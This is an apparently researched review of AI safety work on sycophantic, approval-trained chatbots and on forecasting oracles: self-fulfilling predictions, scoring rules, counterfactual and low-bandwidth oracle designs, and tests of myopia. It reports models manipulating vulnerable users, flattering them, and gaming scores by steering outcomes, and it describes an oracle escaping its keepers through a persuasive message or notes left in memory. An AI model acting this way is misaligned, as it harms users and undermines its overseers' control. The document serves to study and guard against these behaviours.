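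Standard tests did little to reveal the problem. When only 2% of the therapy users were susceptible, the trained model scored the same as the original on measures of sycophancy and toxicity.

The team also gave one model a private space to reason before answering. There, the model nearly always presented the harmful advice as good for the user, and quite often it openly considered manipulating the user for the user's own benefit. Written reasoning does not always show how a model reached its answer, so this may not have been a plan. Training could have produced both the behavior and the justification for it.

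All the users in the experiment were simulated, and the researchers designed them so that exploiting them would be rewarded. The results therefore show what behavior training can produce when such users exist, but they don't measure how common such users are. Training over longer conversations, of up to ten turns, was too unstable to produce noticeably more harm.

A model usually has no information about the paid rater who will score its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general. A chatbot trained on users' approval could learn to tailor its tricks to each user, because users reveal a good deal about themselves in conversation. It has even more information if it can access earlier chats.

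### How flattery affects people

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied how much commercial models flatter users and how this affects people. They gave 11 models from seven developers thousands of requests for advice and descriptions of bad behavior. On average, the models endorsed what the user had done 49% more often than people did. On 2,000 Reddit posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time. They also endorsed 47% of actions involving harm, deception or illegality.

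The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed or criticized their behavior. On a seven-point scale, those whose chatbot endorsed them rated themselves about one point more in the right and half a point less willing to make amends. They also trusted the chatbot more and rated their likelihood of using it again 13% higher.

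In the other two experiments, participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read a single reply. They trusted the reply less when told it came from an AI rather than a human, but knowing this did not protect their judgment. A warm, human-sounding tone made no difference to their judgment either. According to Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026), participants rated the flattering and critical systems as equally objective, possibly because the models rarely told users outright that they were right and instead expressed approval in neutral, academic language.

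The comparison chatbot disapproved of the user, so these gaps combine the effects of flattery and criticism. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral version, partly because participants often took neutral replies as approval. The experiments also measured people's intentions right after one conversation. The effects may fade, as with political persuasion, but someone who keeps returning to a flattering chatbot will keep hearing that they are right.

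### Dependence in real conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined how often this kind of influence arises in ordinary use. It analyzed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Language models sorted the conversations so that the researchers did not have to read private chats.

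The study looked for three ways a conversation could lead a user astray:

- The chatbot might distort the user's view of reality, for instance by confirming that government agents are following them.
- It might make moral judgments on the user's behalf, such as whether a partner is abusive.
- It might take over the user's actions, for instance by writing personal messages that the user sends word for word.

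Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, distortion of reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases daily. The other two kinds each appeared in more than one in 10,000 conversations. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle showed at least a moderate risk of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

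These figures describe what a conversation could lead to. The researchers found signs that a user had actually adopted a false belief in 0.048% of conversations, and signs that a user had acted against their own values in 0.018%. Some people sent messages that Claude had drafted and immediately regretted it. Most of those who had adopted false beliefs showed no regret and kept believing them. The study also found severely dependent users, including some who asked whether to shower or eat first.

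In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to those with a moderate or severe risk. They did so less often than average when there were signs that they had acted against their own values, since those signs often included regret. Training on raw ratings would therefore tend to reward much of the behavior that worried the researchers.

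Training on human preferences does not always make a system steadily worse. Sharma and colleagues tested one of Anthropic's preference models, which predict how much people will like a reply and supply a reward during training. They wrote 360 prompts designed to tempt Claude into taking over the user's judgment, and had the preference model choose the best of up to 32 replies to each. This selection did not substantially change how often the replies took over the user's judgment. The preference model had been trained for honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness. It did not share the strong bias of the raw ratings, but it did not correct the behavior either.

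The study covers only one company's chatbot, Claude. The researchers could not follow people from one conversation to the next or see what they did afterwards, so they may have missed people who regretted following Claude's advice but never told it. In tests, the classifier came within one severity level of a human's rating more than 95% of the time, which is accurate enough to show broad patterns but not precise rates. The share of risky conversations in the rated sample rose during 2025, perhaps because users became more willing to confide in Claude or because the people who leave ratings changed.

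### Users who spread a chatbot's messages

Some users went beyond asking a chatbot for advice and began to promote it. Adele Lopez's *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025) collects such cases, found by searching hundreds and perhaps thousands of Reddit accounts by hand. The vast majority of the cases began with GPT-4o. Typically, a user reported having "awakened" a character in ChatGPT, then posted its long manifestos about spirals and consciousness. Many of the manifestos were meant to enter the training data of future models. Many users also campaigned for AI rights or shared prompts that brought out similar characters in other people's chatbots. Some saved a description of their character so they could continue it on another company's model.

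These case reports show that some people behaved this way, but not how common it was, because Lopez had no comparison group of ordinary GPT-4o users and could find only people who posted in public. The reports also cannot show that the chatbot caused the behavior. Lopez found few full transcripts, and in those the user had often begun with a prompt designed to bring out such a character.

Lopez considered several explanations, including a deliberate first step toward takeover, but thought it most likely that the pattern had mostly arisen without malicious intent. A commenter objected to calling it parasitic, because people who sincerely believe a chatbot is conscious might spread its messages out of kindness, as they would help a person in trouble. Lopez replied that the chatbot had also fed users' sense of self-importance, and that a relationship can be parasitic even if the host is willing.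 The reports cannot settle this disagreement, because they contain much more of what the characters wrote than of what the users believed.

The late-April update does not seem to explain the whole episode, because Lopez traced the surge to the beginning of that month and suspected an update from March 27. The reward signal added in late April cannot have caused cases that began before its release, although OpenAI's first statement suggests that the company already used ratings in some form to train its models.

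### Influence-seeking or a product defect

Some users became loyal to GPT-4o because of its answers. When OpenAI withdrew the model, their protests led the company to reverse the decision within a day, and some of the qualities they liked then shaped later models. An AI that wanted to survive might have hoped for similar results, so GPT-4o can look like an early, crude case of an AI seeking influence.

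However, there is little evidence that GPT-4o was pursuing any of this. Selection for approval explains the flattery without a hidden goal, and users had their own reasons to protest. A chatbot that agrees with everyone also tells both supporters and opponents of a policy that they are right, so much of its effect on the wider world cancels out. People still like the chatbot and use it more, which is a real form of influence, but OpenAI could still switch the model off, and eventually did despite the objections.

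The episode is therefore better described as a product defect, though ordinary correction fixed only part of it. The rollback removed an extreme version of a tendency that Cheng and colleagues found in every model they tested. PCWPlus' *Egy korszak véget ér* reported that OpenAI was still putting more emphasis on having ChatGPT disagree with users in October 2026. Some users say the flattery is as bad as ever, but TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* described five tests that suggested otherwise.

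Developers can reduce sycophancy, sometimes easily. Cheng's team found that telling a model to begin its answer with "wait a minute" made it more critical. The commercial incentive is harder to change, because people trust a flattering chatbot more and are more inclined to return to it. Legal pressure may counter that incentive. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 and eight state attorneys general followed in October, as Tech Policy Press reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. The states allege, among other things, that ChatGPT encouraged delusions. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for young users.

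OpenAI could correct the April update quickly because the flattery was blatant and widespread, so many users complained. If the update had behaved like the model in Williams and colleagues' experiment, which misled only 2% of its users, the other 98% would have had nothing to complain about. A trial that measured approval would have shown a slight improvement over the previous version, which would have given OpenAI a reason to release it.

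## A forecaster whose predictions make themselves true

Training on users' approval made GPT-4o flatter them. A forecaster trained on accuracy is scored on what happens, so its score doesn't depend on whether people like its answers. It can still be unsafe, because people act on forecasts they trust, and their actions can change what happens. Suppose millions of investors consult a forecaster with an excellent record, and it gives a bank's shares a 60% chance of collapsing within a month. Many investors sell, the price falls, and worried depositors withdraw their money. The shares may then collapse even though they would probably have been fine if nobody had asked.

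### Forecasts that change the odds

Researchers call this performative prediction, meaning a prediction that changes the chance of the event it describes because people react to it. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) traces the name to the philosophy of language, in which a performative utterance, such as "I promise", changes the world instead of describing it. The sociologist Robert Merton wrote about self-fulfilling prophecies in the 1940s. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) recounts two 1954 proofs, one by Herbert Simon and one by Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, that a public forecast can influence events and still be correct.

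Let *f*(*p*) be the chance of the event after the oracle announces the probability *p*. The announcement is accurate only if *f*(*p*) = *p*, so an accurate oracle has to announce a fixed point of *f*, which is a probability that is still correct after everyone has heard it.

At least one fixed point exists if small changes in the forecast make only small changes in the chance of the event. If people react to a threshold, there may be none. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. One type of patient has a 90% risk, which extra care would cut to 20%. No prediction for these patients can be right, because any prediction above 70% lowers their risk to 20% and any other leaves it at 90%. The prediction with the smallest expected error is exactly 70%, which is just too low to trigger the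 extra care, so a model that minimized its error would leave these patients with a 90% risk of death.

### A false forecast with a better score

An oracle can score better with a false forecast even when an accurate one exists. Suppose it forecasts the chance that a company's share price will crash this month, and announcing a probability *p* makes the actual chance *f*(*p*) = 0.1 + 0.6*p*. If the oracle announces 0%, the chance of a crash is 10%. If it announces 100%, frightened investors raise the chance to 70%. The only accurate forecast is 25%, the solution to *p* = 0.1 + 0.6*p*.

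Suppose also that the oracle's training penalizes squared error. The loss is (1 − *p*)² if the shares crash and *p*² if they don't. On average this comes to

(*p* − *f*(*p*))² + *f*(*p*)(1 − *f*(*p*)).

The first part measures how far the forecast is from the true chance. The second is the variance of the outcome, which is largest when the event has a 50% chance and zero when the outcome is certain (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025, *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*). If forecasts have no influence, the oracle can't change the second part, so it does best by reporting the true chance. Scoring rules with this property are called strictly proper. But once forecasts influence events, the oracle can also lower its loss by making the outcome more predictable.

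| Announced chance | True chance afterwards | Loss from inaccuracy | Loss from unpredictability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 25% | 25% | 0 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| 50% | 40% | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 70% | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.30 |

The honest forecast has an expected loss of 0.1875. A forecast of 0% is false, because the true chance is then 10%, but its expected loss is only 0.1. The expected loss for a forecast *p* is 0.1 + 0.4*p* − 0.2*p*², which rises from *p* = 0 to *p* = 1, so a forecast of 0% has the lowest expected loss.

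In this case the false forecast does some good, since it makes a crash less likely. But that benefit doesn't affect the score. If investors were more nervous and *f*(*p*) were 0.3 + 0.6*p*, the honest forecast would be 75%. The best-scoring forecast would be 100%, which would raise the chance of a crash to 90%.

The usual penalty for language models is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to what happened. This penalty is infinite when *p* is zero, so it rules out announcing 0%, but it still favors a false forecast. In the first example, the forecaster scores best by announcing about 5%, which makes the true chance about 13%.

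### Better scoring rules

Choosing a different strictly proper rule does not remove the problem. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) proved that for every such rule there are situations with a single fixed point in which some false forecast scores better than the fixed point. If people's reactions vary smoothly and somewhat randomly, the best-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point, leaving aside forecasts that rule out some outcome completely.

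For events with two possible outcomes, the error can be made small. If the designers know the maximum amount by which a change in the forecast can shift the true probability, they can write a scoring rule whose best-scoring forecast is as close to the truth as they like. The reward for accuracy rises exponentially with the forecast probability, so a misreport lowers the forecaster's score by more than it could gain by shifting the odds. But accuracy matters enormously for some probabilities and hardly at all for others, and Oesterheld and colleagues proved that this is true of every rule with the same guarantee. They compare it to paying a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy near 67% and a few cents for accuracy near 50%. A model trained this way might forecast badly where the reward for accuracy is small.

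With three or more outcomes, no scoring rule can make the error as small as designers like. As a rough picture, the possible forecasts for three outcomes form a triangular map, where the height at each point is the score an honest forecaster can expect. A misreport along a contour line lowers the score only slightly, but people may react to it in a way that moves the true probabilities uphill, where scores are higher. To penalize such misreports heavily everywhere, a rule would need every contour to curve tightly, which is impossible for contours that cross the middle of the triangle. When the forecaster's influence is small, the remaining error is at least proportional to that influence.

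Oesterheld and colleagues used simulations with squared-error scoring to estimate how large the errors could be. With two outcomes and fairly weak influence, the largest error was half the slope of *f*. If each 10-point change in the forecast shifts the true chance by 2 points, for example, the best-scoring forecast can be wrong by up to 10 points. With five outcomes and 948 randomly generated reactions, the average distance between the forecast and the true probabilities was 0.10, equivalent to a forecast that is 7 points too high for one outcome and 7 points too low for another. In these simplified simulations, the forecaster knows exactly how people will react, and a real forecast would often have less influence.

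### Accurate forecasts that do harm

An oracle that always announced a fixed point would be accurate, but there may be several fixed points with very different consequences. In an example from the same paper, a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. If it announces a 10% chance, few readers withdraw their money and the chance is 10%. If it announces 90%, so many withdraw that the chance is 90%. There is also a fixed point at 60%. The expected squared error is 0.09 at both 10% and 90%, so optimizing only for accuracy gives no reason to prefer the 10% forecast, which would probably save the bank, over the 90% one. The lowest expected squared error, 0.054, comes from falsely announcing that a run is certain, which makes the chance about 95%.

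Armstrong, who co-wrote the 2012 analysis of oracles, has argued that self-confirming predictions can be arbitrarily bad, because they may have nothing to do with what would have happened otherwise. Imagine that a donor has written a charity a check for £1 million. Before handing it over, the donor asks the charity to predict the amount, then gives £1 less than the prediction, with a minimum of zero. The only accurate prediction is zero. If the donor instead gives £1 more than the prediction, up to £2 million, the only accurate prediction is £2 million. The amount on the original check makes no difference, and the results would be the same if the donor adjusted the gift by a penny. Probabilities can behave the same way. Suppose an event has probability *f*(*p*) = 0.01 + 0.98*p* when the oracle announces probability *p*. The chance of the event is only 1% if the oracle announces 0%, yet the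 only accurate forecast is 50%.

Armstrong conceded that real donors are not like this, and that most self-fulfilling predictions only decide situations that could have gone either way. He was more worried about forecasts that lead people to do something new. If the owner of a healthy company hears that next year's profit will be zero, he may expect disaster and close the business, which makes the forecast true. If the forecast is instead ten times the company's present value, he might look for a reckless project that could earn that much. A more capable forecaster could find more of these strange but accurate answers, even if it had no preference about what happened to the company.

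Perdomo proved that an algorithm that can choose its forecasts partly at random can always learn efficiently to make forecasts that match the results on average, however people react to them. But such forecasts can be almost useless. Suppose an event has a 50% chance of happening if the forecast is 50%, is certain to happen if the forecast is higher, and can't happen if it is lower. Always forecasting 50% would match the results on average but have the largest possible expected error. Always forecasting 100% would never be wrong, though whether that is better for anyone depends on the event.

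### Making predictors compete

One possible remedy is to stop rewarding predictability. Boeken and colleagues suggest penalizing only the gap between the forecast and the true chance. In the first share-price example, the penalty would then be 0.01 for announcing 0% and zero for announcing the honest 25%. Nobody can observe the true chance directly, so the scorer has to estimate it from at least two outcomes that followed the same forecast. This might work for thousands of similar patients but not for a single financial crisis. The penalty also treats all fixed points as equally good, so the newspaper's AI could still announce 90%.

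Another approach is to ask for a separate forecast for each action people might take in response. If the hospital asks about the risk of death with and without extra care, the true answers are 20% and 90%, whatever the hospital decides. But now the forecaster can influence the decision. If it claims that extra care would raise the risk to 95%, the hospital will withhold the care and never discover that the claim was false. Lying gives the forecaster an expected loss of 0.09, from its accurate forecast of 90%, whereas honest answers would have led to extra care and an expected loss of 0.16. Boeken and colleagues proved that ordinary scoring rules cannot guarantee honest answers across all the ways forecasts might affect the choice of action.

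Hudson proposes using two or more predictors in a zero-sum competition. With two, each predictor's score is its own accuracy minus the other's. A predictor gains nothing by steering the hospital toward a more predictable option, because that helps both equally. Suppose both falsely claim that extra care would raise the risk to 95%, and the hospital goes by the more favorable forecast for each option. Either predictor could win by switching to the true figure of 20%. The hospital would then provide the care, and the expected loss would be 0.16 for the honest predictor and about 0.72 for the other. A predictor that exaggerated in the other direction, claiming that care would cut the risk to 5%, would score worse than an honest rival.

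Hudson's main theorem is that the decision-maker chooses the option they would have chosen if they had known the true probabilities, whenever the predictors are in equilibrium, meaning that none can improve its score by changing only its own answers. Hudson also proves that, among scoring rules that treat all options and outcomes alike, only zero-sum rules can achieve this. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a rule, so developers would have to adopt one deliberately.

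The main theorem assumes that all the predictors know the true probabilities and that the list of options is detailed enough to cover what people will actually do. Someone who asks only which restaurant to visit leaves the predictor free to influence what they order. Long lists are manageable because the decision-maker can keep dividing the options in half, which takes about ten comparisons for a thousand options. A harder problem is that the forecasts may affect people other than the decision-maker. If investors overhear a company's forecasts for each of its plans, their reactions can change the results of whichever plan it chooses. The theorem also doesn't cover predictors with goals beyond their scores. Two predictors can't both raise their scores by colluding, since the scores sum to zero, but they might collude for some other reason.

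Hudson tested the idea on small neural networks in an artificial world with eight actions and eight outcomes. In the first experiment, the training software adjusted each network partly according to how its forecasts changed the decision. Without competition, the networks became more accurate about the actions that the decision-maker chose. Their accuracy about the full set of actions improved early on but then fell sharply, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. When networks competed under zero-sum scoring, both kinds of accuracy and the results kept improving. In a second experiment, Hudson started with networks that had already learned to manipulate the decision. Competition between two slightly different forecasts from the same network removed this behavior faster and more completely than just ending the reward for it. The experiments show that the method works where the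 researcher has built in an incentive to manipulate, but they don't measure how often such an incentive arises in practice.

### Answering with a range

In *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, Heitzig (2026) aims to remove an oracle's choice between several self-fulfilling answers. Heitzig does not try to stop forecasts from influencing people, since people consult an oracle in order to act on its answers.

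In Heitzig's example, a founder asks an oracle how likely her startup is to succeed, and her investors will also read the answer. A forecast of 10% would come true because investors would withhold money and people would put in less effort, while a forecast of 90% would come true because everyone would work harder. A forecast of 80% would also come true, but it is unstable, because a slightly higher or lower forecast would start a drift toward 90% or 10%. The founder's question gives the oracle no basis for choosing among these answers, yet its choice determines the startup's chance of success.

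Heitzig's oracle would instead report a set of probabilities. A reader might act on any part of the set, so it has to contain every probability that could result from this, and no others. The oracle reports the smallest such set, which the Knaster-Tarski theorem guarantees exists. To find it, the oracle starts with the chance of success if it gave no answer, which is 40% in the example. It then works out the chance if it announced 40%, which is about 31%, and adds that to the set. It repeats this with every combination of the values found so far until no new ones appear.

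For the startup, the resulting set runs from 10% to about 26%, with scattered values up to 40%. It leaves out 80% and 90% because forecasts that start at 40% and adjust to people's reactions drift downward, so they never reach those values. A second version of the rule must include every self-fulfilling value and gives a range from 10% to 90%.

The answer is simpler if the oracle must report a single unbroken range and announcing a range never provokes a more extreme reaction than announcing one of the values in it. If higher forecasts also never lower the chance of the event, the range runs from the probability with no forecast to the fixed point that people would drift toward from there. In the first share-price example, if the chance of a crash without a forecast were 15%, the oracle would answer "15% to 25%".

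The method has drawbacks. A range from 10% to 90% is of little use to the founder. The narrower answer depends heavily on the starting point. If the chance without a forecast had been 85%, the method would have led toward 90% instead of 10%. Somebody also has to choose between the versions of the rule, though they can do so openly and in advance. The oracle needs good estimates of the effects of answers it never gives, and only the answer it does give can be checked against events. If another part of the system must turn the range into a single number, that part ends up choosing the forecast. Heitzig presents the rule partly as a way for LawZero's proposed system to break ties between fixed points.

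### Whether a model would learn to do this

These results show which forecasts earn the best score, but a model may never learn to make them. That depends mainly on whether it trains on outcomes that its own forecasts affected.

Training often doesn't reward a forecaster for making its predictions come true. *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future* (2025) describes a language model that improved by forecasting questions from Polymarket, a prediction market, using only information from before a cutoff date. The questions had already been resolved, so training could not reward the model for influencing the answers.

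Suppose instead that a developer publishes a model's forecasts, records what happens, and retrains the model on the results. This need not teach the model to manipulate, because ordinary training treats the latest results as given and moves the forecast toward them. In the first share-price example, if the model starts by announcing 0%, crashes happen 10% of the time, so the forecast moves to 10%. That raises the chance to 16%, so the forecast moves to 16%, then to about 20%, and eventually settles near the honest 25%. Oesterheld and colleagues showed that several training methods of this kind lead to fixed points under suitable conditions. The starting forecast determines which fixed point the model reaches. In the bank-run example, a model that starts below 60% ends up announcing 10%, and one that starts above 60% ends up announcing 90%. Retraining could therefore cause a bank run because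 of an unlucky starting point, but it would not favor the run for being predictable.

The danger is greater if the model's training takes into account how its forecasts influence events. Developers might want this, since a forecaster that anticipates people's reactions sounds more accurate. In *On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables*, Tsov, Kirev and colleagues (2025) studied yes-or-no events whose probability shifts in proportion to the forecast. They found that minimizing the loss with this influence included can have larger side effects than methods that ignore it. In the share-price example, retraining that ignores this influence leads to 25%, while full minimization leads to 0%.

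Hudson lists four ways in which a model could come to exploit its influence even if nobody builds this into its training:

- It might search through possible forecasts for the one with the best expected score, either by design or because it learned to do so.
- Some process besides ordinary training, such as competition between companies, might favor models that do it.
- A model trained only on historical data might carry a habit of seeking good scores into a setting where its forecasts matter.
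- Developers might build powerful models by methods that do not rely on the usual gradual adjustment of weights.

Competition would have this effect only in some markets. If each company's model forecasts a different share price, a model that always announces 0% will have a better record than an honest one (a loss of 0.1 rather than 0.1875) and may attract more customers. If all the models forecast the same share price, any influence on that price changes how unpredictable it is, which affects every model's score equally. The most accurate model then wins, as in Hudson's zero-sum competition.

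No published experiment seems to have tested whether a language model learns to make self-fulfilling forecasts when it is trained on the outcomes. Researchers could have a model forecast prices for simulated traders who read its answers, retrain it on what happened, and check whether its forecasts drift away from the true frequencies. The evidence so far consists of proofs about ideal forecasters and experiments with small networks.

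A takeover by this route would need many forecasts that all push events in the same direction. A preference for predictable outcomes might produce them, and Hudson repeats an extreme version of the worry, that a dead person is more predictable than a living one. But the most predictable outcome is not always one that favors AI control. In the share-price examples, it is calm in one market and a crash in another. A model that tries to do well only on the current question also has no reason to make later questions easier. The more realistic danger is a widely trusted forecaster that repeatedly steers people toward outcomes nobody chose, especially if governments and banks consult the same one. Developers can reduce this danger by training only on events that the model's forecasts could not have affected, but such events will become rarer as people rely on the model more.

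## Oracles limited by what they can say, remember and be rewarded for

One way to keep a forecaster from exploiting its influence is to score only the forecasts that had no influence. Armstrong and O'Rorke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, turned this idea into an oracle design and proposed a second design that restricts the oracle to a short list of answers. They intended both to be safe even if the oracle is far more intelligent than its keepers and has a reason to escape.

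### An oracle with a reason to escape

Nobody knows how persuasive a very intelligent oracle would be, so Armstrong and O'Rorke assumed the worst case, in which the oracle could print at least one message that would lead to its release and knows which one. In each episode of their model, the oracle receives a question, prints one message and collects its reward. It earns the highest possible reward if it gets out and less otherwise, so an oracle that maximizes its reward will print the message that frees it, whatever the question was.

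A design that is safe against this oracle is also safe against weaker ones, so its builders don't have to estimate how easily a guard would give in. But the model assumes that the oracle can affect the world only through its answers. The keepers can therefore change only two things, the reward and the list of possible messages.

### Rewards for answers that nobody reads

The counterfactual oracle has a different reward. Each question goes through three steps:

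1. The oracle answers, and a random draw decides whether to erase the answer before anyone sees it. The chance of erasure is small, say 1%.
2. If the draw spares the answer, the system shuts the oracle down with a reward of zero. Only then do people read the answer.
3. If the draw erases the answer, nobody ever reads it. An automated system waits to see what happens, compares this with the answer and rewards the oracle for accuracy.

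The oracle gains nothing by persuading its reader to open the box, because its reward is already fixed at zero by the time anyone reads the answer. The answer affects the reward only in the other 1% of cases, when it is erased and nobody reads it. The reward is *I* × *S*(*F*, *o*), where *I* is 1 if the answer is erased and 0 otherwise, *S* is a proper scoring rule, *F* is the true value and *o* is the answer. The oracle therefore does best by forecasting what will happen if nobody reads its forecast.

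In the earlier share-price example, announcing a probability *p* made the chance of a crash 0.1 + 0.6*p*, and the best-scoring forecast was a false 0%. Suppose the chance is 15% when nobody publishes a forecast. A counterfactual oracle then has an expected squared error of 0.1275 if it answers 15% and 0.15 if it answers 0%, so the false forecast no longer scores best. But once investors read the 15% forecast, the chance of a crash rises to 19% and the forecast is no longer correct.

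Armstrong and O'Rorke demonstrated this gap with a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 invented companies. When people saw a forecast, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the forecast. If a company would have earned 6 and people saw a forecast of 6, it earned 7.8. The only accurate public forecast would have been 10.5. The network trained only on erased forecasts, and its error fell to zero on those but not on the forecasts that people read.

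Heitzig objects that anyone who asks a question intends to read the answer, so a counterfactual answer describes a world the reader is not in. In Heitzig's example, a startup founder would learn her chances of success in a world where neither she nor her investors had seen a forecast. The objection concerns usefulness more than safety, and it doesn't apply to a question about next week's rain, because a forecast can't change the weather. It applies most to markets and elections, where an ordinary forecaster's influence is also most dangerous.

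If 1% of answers are erased, the oracle needs 100,000 questions to obtain 1,000 training examples, and its users have to do without an answer after each erasure. Armstrong and O'Rorke warn against asking a second oracle the same question. Rubi Hudson and Johannes Treutlein, in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, expect users would want to ask again anyway, perhaps in different words. If they get an answer and act on it, the erased answer is scored in a world that a forecast has influenced.

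The oracle can answer only questions that an automated system can check later. Asking whether a medical treatment works is useless unless somebody tests the treatment after the answer is erased. In 2019, Armstrong's post *Contest* offered $1,000 for good questions. According to *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest*, the best questions for a counterfactual oracle were about what people would have produced if they had done some difficult work themselves. One entry proposed having the oracle predict the most popular posts on a forum for AI safety research and rewarding its predictions for resembling the real posts.

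A commenter on the contest warned that, with such questions, someone else might build a hostile AI before the forum posts appear in the world where nobody reads the oracle's answer, and that AI might write some of the posts. An accurate oracle would then pass the hostile AI's text to the oracle's readers. Forecasting only a short way ahead would reduce this risk.

### Answers from a fixed list

The low-bandwidth oracle can only pick from a list of answers written by its keepers, who don't expect any of them to lead to its release. People read every answer, and the reward depends on what happens afterwards. For example, if asked which of 101 companies' shares will do best next week, the oracle could receive a reward of 1 for naming the best performer, 0.9 for the eleventh-best and 0 for the worst.

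Bandwidth is the amount of information an answer can carry, measured in bits. A choice between two answers carries one bit, and each further bit doubles the number of possible answers, so an answer chosen from a list of 1,024 carries 10 bits (2¹⁰ = 1,024). The keepers can read a list of that length in advance and think about what each answer might lead to.

However, this limit applies to a single question. The answers to a thousand such questions can carry 10,000 bits, as much as 1,250 characters of ordinary text, or about 200 words. The number of possible sequences of answers has more than 3,000 digits, so nobody could review them all. The oracle could also have an effect without spelling out a message, since a thousand recommendations about whom to hire and what to buy could change an organization in ways that no single recommendation could.

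Armstrong and O'Rorke describe a small version of this problem. Suppose the keepers are confident that any 5-bit message is safe, but their question has 1,024 possible answers. They could ask one oracle for the first 5 bits and another for the last 5. Each would choose from 32 harmless fragments, but the fragments combine into 1,024 messages, some of which might be dangerous. The method is safe only if the keepers can check and reward the first half before they ask for the second, and if each oracle cares only about its reward for the present question.

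Even a one-bit answer can have large effects, such as a "yes" to the question of whether to connect the oracle to the internet. Since people read the answers, an oracle rewarded for correct answers can also gain by making its answers come true. Suppose that, with no announcement, share A has a 50% chance of being the week's best performer and share B has a 30% chance. Naming A, a giant company, raises its chance to 55%. Naming B, a tiny company whose price moves easily, raises its chance to 70%. The oracle is therefore more likely to be rewarded if it names B, even when it can only choose between these two answers. Armstrong and O'Rorke therefore recommend questions where announcing an answer doesn't change which answer is best.

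This design can help with some questions that have no measurable answer. To find a promising research project, the keepers could fund the oracle's choice and another project picked at random, then reward the oracle if they judge its choice better a year later. But this rewards the oracle for choosing a project that people will like, much as users' ratings rewarded GPT-4o for flattery. *Contest* gives the example of a million candidate projects. Choosing one takes only about 20 bits, but nobody could examine the consequences of funding each one.

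A counterfactual oracle can answer a version of the same question. Its keepers ask which project it expects to outperform the others most consistently. They commit in advance that if the draw erases the answer, they will fund two randomly chosen projects for a year and compare the results.

### Forgetting and short-sightedness

An oracle could also gain influence gradually, over many questions. Statelessness and myopia both make this harder, in different ways.

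A stateless oracle carries nothing over from one question to the next, so it can't remember which part of a message it has already sent or which arguments worked on a particular guard. This removes one means of carrying out a plan in stages. A myopic oracle is trained or motivated to do well only on the present question, so it has no motive for such a plan, which could require giving a worse answer today in return for more reward tomorrow.

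An oracle without memory isn't necessarily myopic, and the reverse is also true. Hudson and Treutlein point out that an oracle motivated to maximize its total accuracy would benefit from a rapid stream of easy questions, while one motivated to minimize its total error would benefit if people asked fewer questions. Either could slant its current answer to influence what people ask later, even if it remembered nothing. A myopic oracle would have no such long-term aim, but if it had a good memory, it could use what it remembered about a user to get a better rating for its current reply.

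A language model by itself comes close to being stateless. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as a function from a prompt to an answer, so anything it needs from an earlier exchange has to be in the new prompt. The products people use are different. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, distinguishes three places where such a product can hold information:

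- The weights store what the model learned in training, and they stay fixed while people use it.
- The context is the text the model receives with each question, including the conversation so far.
- External stores hold material such as user profiles and logs.

A chatbot's memory feature saves notes in an external store and adds them to the context of later conversations, so information carries over even though the model itself retains nothing. Developers may also train later models on the logs, so today's answers can influence future weights. *The Pensieve Paradigm* (2026) trained models to manage their own memory. On questions about long documents, they were 5% to 12% more accurate on average than ordinary models while using a quarter of the active context. Gains like these leave developers little commercial reason to keep their systems stateless.

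A memory feature also lets a model leave messages for later runs of itself. A 200-word note carries about as much information as a thousand answers, each chosen from a list of 1,024. Lin recommends that developers make every such store explicit and open to audit. Other records would remain even if the feature were switched off, since users paste old answers into new questions and newspapers report on published forecasts.

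### Testing whether learners stay myopic

Scoring each answer separately seems like an easy way to make a system myopic. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether very simple learners stayed myopic under different training methods. In one test, a learner repeatedly chose to cooperate or defect, and its reward also depended on its own previous move:

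| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting earns half a point more in the current round but a full point less in the next. A learner that always defects averages −0.5 points per round, and one that always cooperates averages 0. The researchers trained the learners to maximize only their score in the current round, so the learners should have defected.

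With a basic training method, they nearly always did. The researchers then added an outer process that trained many learners in parallel and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best. In large populations, learners now often cooperated, even though each one's training still rewarded only the current round. The outer process favored learners whose earlier moves had set them up for good rewards.

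Another standard method, Q-learning, failed even without an outer process. In three of five runs, the learner kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time. It seldom changed its move between rounds, so most of its experience was of cooperating after cooperating, which earned 0, or defecting after defecting, which earned −0.5. This made cooperating look about as good as defecting.

Developers of commercial models also train several versions and keep the one that performs best. Even if they train every version on single answers, choosing between versions by how many users return after a month would reward effects that take a month to appear.

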